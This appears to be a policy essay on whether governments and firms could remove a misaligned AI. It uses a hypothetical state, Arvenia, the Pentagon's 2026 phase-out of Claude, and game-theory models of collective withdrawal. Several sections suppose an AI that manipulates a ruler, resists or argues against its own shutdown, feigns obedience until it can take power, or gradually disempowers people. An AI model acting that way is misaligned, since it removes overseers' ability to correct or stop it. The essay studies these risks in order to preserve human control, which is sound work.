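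These were small models with a narrow loyalty, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a system that could run a country. The result about training data is more useful, and it supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors should see a model's data and code as well as question the model. But that access would help Arvenians less, because their system's fault is accidental. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had a politician to name and planted examples to find, whereas Arvenia's AI system serves nobody in particular and learned its goal from ordinary records of public disorder. Forethought also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places, so that people can tell if the model is later altered. Arvenia's system would still match its fingerprint, since the fault was there from the start.

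Models can also take sides without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in simulated organizations and found that they tended to favor their supervisor's personal interests, even at the organization's expense. The bias was stronger when a model reported to the chief executive than when it reported to the board or an outside auditor. If this carries over to governments, an AI system that reports only to a president may give slanted advice to any official who tries to check the president's power. A system that reported to a council or an audit court might be easier to correct.

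### One person to persuade

Harari argues that dictatorships are more exposed to AI than democracies because an AI system would have fewer people to win over. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". If it manipulated an American president, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large companies and campaign groups.

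In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari thinks that an AI adviser would find a paranoid autocrat very easy to manipulate, and he draws on the history of courts to support this. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Concubines, eunuchs and counsellors learned to exploit the fears of sultans and Chinese emperors, and whoever controlled the ruler controlled the empire. An AI adviser would be a subordinate that the ruler could not control.

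Part of this argument also applies to keeping power. An AI system that has won over Arvenia's president needs to keep one person's trust, perhaps for decades, while in a democracy elections regularly replace the people it has persuaded. Harari also stresses that democracies have courts, a free press and other ways to notice and correct mistakes at the centre. A centralized system run by AI, he says, would sooner or later make a terrible mistake with nothing in place to correct it.

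The comparison assumes that a democracy's institutions make decisions independently. One of Forethought's scenarios describes an army whose officers nearly all take strategic advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell every officer at once that a coup has broad support and has practically succeeded, so nobody resists. A legislature, a supreme court and fifty governors who used one AI adviser would offer less protection than Harari suggests. The argument also relies on evidence from human courtiers, and a eunuch who understood an emperor's fears had advantages that an AI system may or may not share. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much AI will improve on existing methods of persuasion, since people may already be fairly good at resisting them.

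### Could the ruler order a shutdown?

An AI system that keeps its power by persuading one person may lose it if its opponents can persuade that person instead. Arvenia's president would not have to win a vote or convince eight thousand company boards to remove it. The Roman emperor Tiberius removed a powerful subordinate this way. He lived on Capri and dealt with the capital largely through Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard. In AD 31, having grown suspicious, Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read.

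Tiberius had learned of the danger, had an officer the guard would obey, and could still govern without Sejanus. Arvenia's president might have none of these advantages.

The AI system is unlikely to warn the president in its summaries, and censorship may keep other warnings from reaching the palace. Harari, in an interview reported in Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026), expects that in about ten years rulers might face a crisis in which they follow the machine's instructions without understanding the reasons. He also notes that AI systems, unlike animals, can join the debate about how people should treat them. They know a user's history, may talk with that user for hours a day, and could use that time to argue their own case. A president who began to have doubts would probably discuss them with the AI system, because it drafts all the president's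 other decisions. A warning might still reach the president from an outside source, such as a foreign leader, a doctor or a relative who never uses the system.

A convinced president then needs someone to carry out the order. If the order passes through the AI system, the outcome depends on how the system weighs obedience against its other goals. Forethought describes military robots whose developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Arvenia's system, which treats its own replacement as disorder, would face a similar conflict. It might obey, report the president to the police, or send the order to an office that closed years ago. Giving the order in person to technicians and guards would be safer, if Arvenia still employs any. Even with willing staff and a model that does not resist, carrying out such an order takes work, as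 the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude from its systems showed in 2026.

After the shutdown, people would have to pay pensions, dispatch ambulances and command the army without the AI system. If they couldn't, the president might switch it back on within the week. This dependence would also make the threat of a shutdown less convincing. If the AI system could predict the chaos, it could accurately describe it to the president as a reason not to shut it down.

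Perhaps the largest obstacle is that the president, the one person whose order might be enough to switch off the AI system, could also have the most to lose by giving it. By Svolik's figures, most of the dictators who fell by unconstitutional means fell to coups, which is why a dictator would want AI police and soldiers. Switching the system off would remove the president's protection from rivals and the public just when both had most reason to act. A president could therefore understand that the system was misaligned and still prefer it to a general with an army.

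### What would leave a way back

Arvenia is an extreme case. A state could centralize its AI and still keep the means to remove it. Forethought expects automation to spread gradually, even if military competition speeds it up, so governments will have many chances to decide which human jobs to keep.

Human commanders may be the most valuable. They would not need enough soldiers to defeat the rest of the army, since small forces have often taken power when others stood aside. A few units with their own radios, vehicles and ammunition, all independent of the AI system, could guard the data centres and shut the system down. They would be far less useful if the drones were still flying and opposed them, so they would need control over something the drones depend on, such as fuel, communications or launch sites.

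Some inexpensive preparations would shorten the chaos after a shutdown, such as printing a list of pensioners and a manual for running the power grid, and holding a yearly exercise in which ministries work without AI for a few days. They would also weaken the AI system's best argument against being shut down.

A state can also divide its work among separate AI systems. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several independent providers and that no single person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. If Arvenia's police, army and treasury each used a different system, one system might expose another's misconduct or keep essential services going during a shutdown. Forethought acknowledges that the protection would be weaker if all the providers had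 used the same company's AI to develop their systems.

Some of these safeguards could make a misaligned AI harder to remove. For example, requiring five officials to approve any major order makes it harder for a president to misuse AI, but also harder to turn it off. A state could require many signatures to give an AI system more authority and only one or two to suspend it, but then a plotter who obtained those signatures could disable the country's defences.

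Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these arrangements on the way to seizing power. A dictator would have particular reason to remove human commanders, because they are the people most likely to stage a coup. But many dictators have kept rival security services so that no single commander could overthrow them, and they might distrust a single AI system for the same reason. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI could make ambitious people less willing to use it for a power grab, since the AI might turn on them. Harari advises autocrats not to rush to embrace AI. A dictator who took that advice, even for selfish reasons, would leave Arvenia with more human officers and clerks, and so with a better chance of removing an AI system that later went wrong.

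### Would an obedient AI have proved itself safe?

Suppose Arvenia's AI-run government began with a coup in which a small group used AI to seize the state. People discussing Forethought's report online have disagreed about whether such a coup would make a later AI takeover more or less likely.

One argument is that people who seize power with AI also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take that power from them. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leaders could not rely on human staff to supervise the AI. They would have to trust it with weapons, communications and secrets, and they would already have dismantled the institutions that might have stopped it. Forethought's report similarly says that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed for a time, until the AI seized power from the coup's leaders.

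The reply is that a successful coup would suggest the risk of a later AI takeover was lower than it had seemed beforehand. If AI systems could take over a country, did so on someone's instructions and then handed the power to that person, their developers had apparently made them obedient. A coup might also end the race between AI developers within that country, removing one reason for carelessness, although the race with other countries could continue.

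The strength of this evidence depends on what a misaligned AI would have done in the same position. A system that expected to be caught if it seized power openly might find a human ruler useful for years. The ruler could sign treaties, reassure foreign governments and appear on television while the system gained control of more factories and weapons. An obedient system and a patient misaligned one would then both hand over power after the coup, so the handover would do little to distinguish them. It would be stronger evidence if the AI could already have ruled without human help, because the AI would then have given up power it could have kept.

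This also makes it hard to say whether such a coup is a human takeover or an AI one. A leader might sincerely believe they govern the country even though the AI system is certain to prevail in the end. Removing the AI depends less on who appears to be in charge than on whether the AI would accept losing its position. A ruler could test this in stages, by handing one ministry back to human officials, then the police, then the army, and watching for resistance. A patient system might give up the ministry without resisting, but it would find it much harder to give up the army and still keep its power. Testing the army early, while the ruler still has some human soldiers to take over, would therefore reveal more.

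## How long did it take the Pentagon to remove one AI model?

In 2026 the US Defense Department took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The department is a large hierarchy under one command, so the case gives some idea of how a state like Arvenia might carry out an order to remove an AI system. It was a fairly easy case, since Claude was not misaligned and did not control the department.

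### The dispute and the order

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's reply that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical tool. The Pentagon also argued that the rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic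 feared.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, and the department announced the designation two days later. The designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Until then the government had taken such steps only against foreign companies, such as Huawei.

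CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the March 6 memo that implemented the order. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using them in work for the department. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

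The 180-day deadline passed on September 2. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC received the same statement on October 5, 220 days after the president's order and about five weeks after the deadline.

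The BBC had asked because several people told it that Claude was still in wide use. Its report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites former officials and contractors who said the department had used Claude as recently as the week before for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Several also described its use in Maven, the department's main platform for organizing intelligence, which Palantir operates. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Some of the BBC's sources may have been describing earlier use, but a senior official may also have been too optimistic about what was still running, which would have mattered a great deal if Claude had been dangerous.

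### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that replacing one model with another was simple. Most of the work involved what people had built around the model. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Maven relied on prompts and automated sequences of tasks that developers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as choose a new model. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose the AI agents they had made for searching large amounts of data.

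New systems also needed security approval before they could run on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the department takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished in about seven months, so either most of its systems were simpler to replace or it sped up the approvals.

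Some staff delayed on purpose. One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully to a rival or to dismantle their Claude systems in a way they could quickly reverse. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Many of these people thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and they had only recently persuaded military users to trust AI at all.

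The war with Iran made removing Claude harder. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, the day after the president's order, and the military was already using Claude to sift intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

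The department's own forecast was much more optimistic. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael said on March 17 that the leading models had very similar workflows, that he expected "minimal" disruption, and that he was pretty confident of meeting the six-month deadline. The department missed that deadline by a small margin.

The amount of disruption is harder to judge. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but said this was largely because those systems lacked features such as the ability to build agents. Michael had a policy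 to defend and the staff had lost a tool they liked, so neither side's impressions are conclusive.

Switching may also have caused errors that nobody counted. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust machines too much), worried that people who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

### What made the removal possible

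One office set the deadline for the whole department and decided who could have more time, so Hegseth did not need to persuade each command that leaving Claude was in its interest. Civilian agencies, which the president's order also covered, moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies had probably built less on Claude, and none of them was using it in a war.

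The order also applied to contractors, who had to certify that they no longer used Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had begun replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Lockheed Martin said it would comply and expected little trouble, because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. But Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

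Rival models were available almost at once. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the president's order, and the department had deployed its models by mid-March. Google and xAI followed. The department had been slow to prepare for such a switch. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they could lose access to it. Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

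Anthropic did not obstruct the change either, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help. However, the company could not have switched Claude off for the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Hegseth's officials had at first justified the designation partly by the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, but the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

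The department therefore could not rely on the provider to switch Claude off, as it could with an ordinary hosted model, and had to remove it from its own systems one by one. Armies have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since a supplier with an off switch could stop a weapon or an intelligence system during a battle. But it would also eliminate one of the quickest ways to stop a misaligned model.

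### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had issued it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court considered it enough that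 Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Neither court made the department keep Claude, so the removal continued throughout the litigation. Lin's March order expressly left the department free to move to other suppliers. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

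National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the restrictions as binding despite the California decision, because the designation the appeals court upheld is enough to keep them in force. This suggests that a government may still be able to bind its suppliers under one law after losing in court on another.

It is not yet clear whether the removal will last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic won, the department would not have to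 buy Claude again, but contractors could return to it more easily.

Some parts of the government had hardly stopped using Anthropic's models. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos around April, in the middle of the phase-out. One BBC source said Pentagon employees used Claude and Mythos "throughout the whole period of the controversy". If Claude had been misaligned, a newer model from the same developer might have brought back the fault the department was trying to remove.

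### A model that did not resist

Claude had far less power in the Pentagon than the AI system has in Arvenia. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, because it sat on top of existing software, summarized information, and had no connection to weapons. It influenced what officers read, and perhaps which targets they considered, but people could ignore or work around it. It also did nothing to prevent its removal, whereas Arvenia's AI system could, for example, find faults in every rival that applied for certification.

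Even so, people delayed Claude's removal without any encouragement from the model, because they liked it, had work to finish, and expected the order to be reversed. A misaligned system could benefit from similar delays just by being useful, without manipulating anyone.

The first three steps of removal were also unusually easy here. Nobody had to detect a hidden fault or trace it to its source, because the dispute was about the terms of a contract, and the president and the defence secretary both wanted Claude removed. Arvenia would probably have neither advantage.

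Seven months is therefore not a good estimate for Arvenia, and it isn't a strict minimum either. The department could have cut Claude off in days, as civilian agencies did, if it had been willing to do without Claude's work for a while, but it chose a gradual phase-out so that it could keep fighting. The figure is most useful as a rough guide to how long a large hierarchy needs to replace one AI supplier without stopping work, when its leaders are determined and other suppliers are ready.

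The case provides much less evidence about doing without AI altogether, because OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models took over Claude's work. If those models had shared a dangerous flaw with Claude, the switch would have achieved nothing. Now that the department has several suppliers, it should find it easier to drop any one of them next time, but dropping all of them may be getting harder. One official told Vincent that staff must now run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

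## Why would firms and governments struggle to withdraw AI together?

The Pentagon could drop Claude because one office had the authority to set a deadline for everyone, but no office has that authority over the eight thousand firms in the pluralistic economy. Although each firm could cancel its AI contract tomorrow, they may all keep renewing for years, including firms whose directors would prefer an economy without these systems.

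### Losing control without a takeover

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Christiano observes that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to increase an investor's wealth on paper than the investor's real control over resources. As firms and governments give more work to AI systems trained on such measures, the measures drift away from what people care about. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving the measures and adding rules against abuse. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to correct without AI, and large attempts at reform meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers". A state that sharply slowed its use of AI would fall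 behind economically and militarily.

In the essay's second half, some AI systems do seek influence, and they behave well at first because good behaviour gains them more influence. Even then, the change can happen quietly. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order one day and finding that the automated forces ignore it.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not easily go back after delegating their work to, say, 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from changing course. Christiano said that almost none of the "people" doing anything in the world would want the change reversed.

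In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch considers disasters caused by a process that continues no matter who carries out each step, rather than by any single company or AI system. Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they need nobody else, and goods become cheap and plentiful. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from these companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom, while stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When people finally ask officials to shut the companies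 down, officials find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Stopping one company in this story achieves little, because another takes its place. But the restaurant example also offers some hope because, as Critch points out, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

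Both essays are thought experiments, and Christiano admits that any precise version of the story is very unlikely to come true. They are more useful for identifying pressures than for forecasting.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) generalizes from these pressures, arguing that AI could weaken two kinds of influence that help keep economies, states and cultures serving people. People exert the first on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second exists because these systems cannot run without people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

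Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so people account for most of both demand and supply. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. AI workers are also cheap to copy, and employers don't owe them a minimum wage or social security contributions. As AI replaces paid work, people have less to spend, and what they want has less effect on what the economy produces.

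Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, students stop training for it and firms stop teaching it, even before AI can do it well. An economy could therefore lose the trained workers it would need to replace AI years before anyone proposes withdrawing it.

Governments also come to need people less, which makes them less accountable to the public, as oil revenue can. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would cut its own income if it ordered firms to give up AI. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need AI help to challenge those laws.

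AI also changes culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with those followers. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea depends less on its followers to survive. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it miss more. Some people already have AI friends or romantic partners, and are unlikely to vote for a law that would switch those companions off.

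One case also suggests that replacing an AI model may not remove everything people disliked about it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney, which did little real harm. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

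The state can restrain the economy, and public opinion can restrain the state, but influence also runs the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes. Government support can also create a new weakness. If the state taxes AI firms and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep an income but now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

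Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Misaligned systems would make it worse. Most of their evidence is historical, and in every historical case the economy and the state still needed people, so it can't show how strong the effect would be once they didn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the effect directly, for instance by measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

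### A hundred firms

To illustrate the role of competition with invented numbers, suppose 100 firms would each earn $100 million a year if none used AI. An AI system adds $20 million to its owner's profit but costs each of the other 99 firms $0.5 million by steering credit and contracts away from them. When every firm uses AI, each gains $20 million from its own system and loses $49.5 million to the others' systems, leaving it with $70.5 million. Every firm would earn more if they all stopped.

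But a firm that withdraws alone gives up $20 million and still suffers from the other 99 systems, so its profit falls to $50.5 million. If the other 99 firms have all withdrawn, the last one can earn $120 million by keeping its AI or $100 million by withdrawing it. Keeping AI pays $20 million more whatever the others do, so no firm withdraws. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A law requiring every AI system to have an off switch would not solve it, because these firms can already switch their systems off and choose not to.

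The result changes if an AI system is worth more when other firms have one too. In the invented economy, many AI systems favour suppliers whose systems favour them in return, so a firm loses those benefits as its trading partners withdraw. If the $20 million advantage shrinks by $0.5 million for every other firm that withdraws, it eventually becomes a disadvantage, because the last firms with AI still pay for their systems but have few partners left to exchange favours with.

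| Other firms that have withdrawn | Change in a firm's profit if it withdraws (fixed advantage) | Change in a firm's profit if it withdraws (shrinking advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| 20 | −$20 million | −$10 million |
| 40 | −$20 million | $0 |
| 60 | −$20 million | +$10 million |
| 99 | −$20 million | +$29.5 million |

If the advantage of keeping AI shrinks as firms withdraw it, the first firms to withdraw still lose money. But once 41 have withdrawn, every remaining firm gains by following, and withdrawal spreads by itself. Likewise, in Critch's restaurant example, moving a large group is easier than moving one member.

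A government could pay the first firms to give up AI. The first firm would need $20 million to cover its loss, the second $19.5 million, and so on, for a total of $410 million across the first 40. The payments could then stop, since no firm would want to return alone. If the advantage of using AI were fixed, the government would have to pay all 100 firms $20 million every year, or impose a larger fine on any firm that used AI. The payments would total $2 billion a year, less than the $2.95 billion the firms would together gain from a world without AI.

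Real firms would differ in how many others had to leave before they did. If one of 100 firms would leave without waiting for any others, a second would leave once one other had gone, a third once two had gone, and so on, then all 100 would leave. But if the second firm waited for two others, only the first would leave. These two markets differ only in one firm's threshold, so even a well-informed government might not know which one it had.

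### A country that does not take part

The firms also answer to different governments. Suppose a country with 30 of the 100 firms bans AI and other countries do not. With a fixed advantage, its firms' profits fall from $70.5 million to $65 million. Profits at the 70 firms abroad rise to $85.5 million because they face fewer rival AI systems.

A larger country would do better. If it had 50 of the firms, its ban would raise their profits to $75 million, because the ban would remove half the systems harming them. Firms abroad would earn even more, $95.5 million. A government concerned mainly with its citizens' incomes might accept that, but one that feared a war would worry about the gap, since a richer rival can buy more weapons and its firms could reinvest their extra profit and grow faster.

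With a shrinking advantage, a ban in a country with 50 firms could free everyone else too, because it would take the world past the tipping point and firms abroad would gain by following. A ban in the country with 30 firms would not reach that point, and its own firms would have good reason to lobby for repeal. The careful countries that fall behind in Christiano's and Critch's stories resemble the country with 30 firms.

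Two governments could also agree to withdraw together, but each would need to know the other had done so. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, doubt that rival states would keep a voluntary moratorium on developing dangerous AI. Armies want the capabilities the moratorium would ban, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Withdrawing AI already in use could be even harder to verify, since running a model takes less hardware than training one.

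### When removal itself does harm

A firm in the example loses only money by withdrawing AI, but a hospital or power company might no longer be able to provide its service.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the difficulty of withdrawing AI "irreversible entanglement". AI systems begin with emails and paperwork, then run whole departments and supply chains. They set a pace that only other AI systems can match, so each use creates a need for more. People lose the skills to take over. Eventually AI resembles the power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense harm. Armies become dependent too, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Each step looks sensible when someone takes it because it saves time or money.

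The longer the 100 firms rely on AI, the less they would gain by withdrawing together. Suppose that each year of reliance adds $5 million to a firm's annual cost of working without AI, because its staff lose skills. After five years, a joint withdrawal would leave each firm with $75 million, more than the $70.5 million it earns with AI. After six years, it would leave only $70 million, and the firms would no longer want to withdraw even if they could all agree to. Retraining staff would bring the cost back down, but until then the firms would earn less than they did with AI.

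Withdrawing AI from essential services would put lives at risk. A minister who ordered hospitals to stop using AI would get the blame for any patients who died in the confusion, while it might not be clear who was to blame for the harm from leaving it in place. This gives officials a reason to delay even when they believe removal is right.

Still, "irreversible" is probably too strong. Engineers routinely switch off parts of a power grid for repair, and a hospital could return scheduling to its staff while keeping AI for reading scans. A country may also depend on AI in general without depending on the particular systems that are misaligned. If trustworthy replacements exist, switching to them may avoid most of the harm from removal, much as the Pentagon kept working by switching models. If they don't, people would have to do the work themselves, and their loss of skills would be a much more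 serious problem.

### Could people respond as the problem grows?

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the case for responding later to a gradual loss of human influence. A sudden AI takeover might leave no time to react, but a gradual loss would give people years to study it as it happened. They would understand it better than anyone can today, and they could use powerful AI to help.

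Davidson also thinks coordination would be manageable. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. The states also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the firms in the fixed-advantage example are divided among three countries, with about 33 in each, and all three countries have withdrawn AI. A country that secretly went back to AI would raise its firms' profits from $100 million to $104 million. If the other two noticed within a year and went back as well, everyone's profits would fall to $70.5 million. The first country's firms would have gained $4 million once and would lose $29.5 million every year afterwards.

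This works only if countries detect cheating quickly. Davidson also wrote out the strongest opposing case, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. One country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, which neither government will allow. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their side. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because power would probably be concentrated in fewer hands, which would make agreement easier.

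Much of Davidson's reply assumes well-aligned AI, which is its main weakness when applied to misaligned AI control. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders that they were losing power and help them reach a deal. Davidson is much more sympathetic to the case for gradual disempowerment if alignment remains unsolved, because people would then have to rely on misaligned advisers. In the invented economy, the AI systems that could explain the problem are already hiding losses from auditors.

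Commenters on Davidson's essay disagreed about whether leaders would still have enough power to act. One defended Kulveit and colleagues by pointing to Britain, where the king has little say over much of what officials do in his name. Another replied that British kings did not lose power quietly, citing Charles I, whom Parliament's supporters beheaded, and James II, who lost the throne. On this view, leaders would notice AI taking their power and fight back. Both may be partly right, since a leader could notice the loss and still be unable to get anyone to follow orders.

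A single firm or government can also start withdrawing AI without an agreement. One bank could return lending decisions to its staff, and one country could ban AI from its courts. In the 100-firm example, a firm that withdraws alone loses $20 million but saves the other 99 firms a total of $49.5 million. If AI's advantage shrinks as firms withdraw, each withdrawal makes the next one cheaper.

Partial removal would keep some people practiced at working without AI and show others how much they would actually lose by doing so, though it would not end AI control of the whole economy. A firm that withdrew alone might still go bankrupt before that happened, so the best candidates are probably organizations with little competition, such as courts, schools and utilities.

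### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has spent years removing equipment made by two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, from the networks of many separate carriers. Lawmakers feared that China could use the equipment to spy on American phone and internet networks, though the companies deny this. Small carriers had bought it because it was cheap. A carrier that replaced its equipment alone would have paid the full cost, while most of the security benefit went to others. A firm that gave up AI alone would face a similar problem.

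Congress dealt with this in a 2019 law that required carriers to remove the equipment and offered to reimburse the smaller ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved applications to the programme, known as "rip and replace", in 2022. According to techyes' *Huawei zte rip and replace china telecom carriers fcc*, 85 carriers had approved applications, some more than one.

Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion of the $4.98 billion in approved costs, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC reports that carriers therefore received 39.5% of their approved amounts at first, and that many said the shortfall was delaying their work. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies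 (FCC, 2026).

Carriers were slow to finish the work even with full funding. Most had until May 8, 2026, but by mid-June carriers had certified only 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete, about four years after the FCC approved them. On May 1 the FCC had given 26 companies more time and said it expected no further extensions to be necessary, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports. It then granted 30 over the summer and four in September, one of them lasting until March 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). In October it granted 14 more (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*).

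Many of the remaining delays were physical. In the latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of recipients reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits or access to sites. Broadband Breakfast reports that one operator had to move a migratory bird's nest from a pole, and another in Alaska brought materials in by barge and then helicopter because no roads reached its sites. An industry group also warned that the deadline could disrupt rural networks (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026)).

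Firms could replace AI software without most of these delays, because a new model doesn't need steel, a permit or good weather. A firm that rents a hosted model can sometimes switch to another within days, so four years is a poor estimate of the time needed to replace one AI supplier with another.

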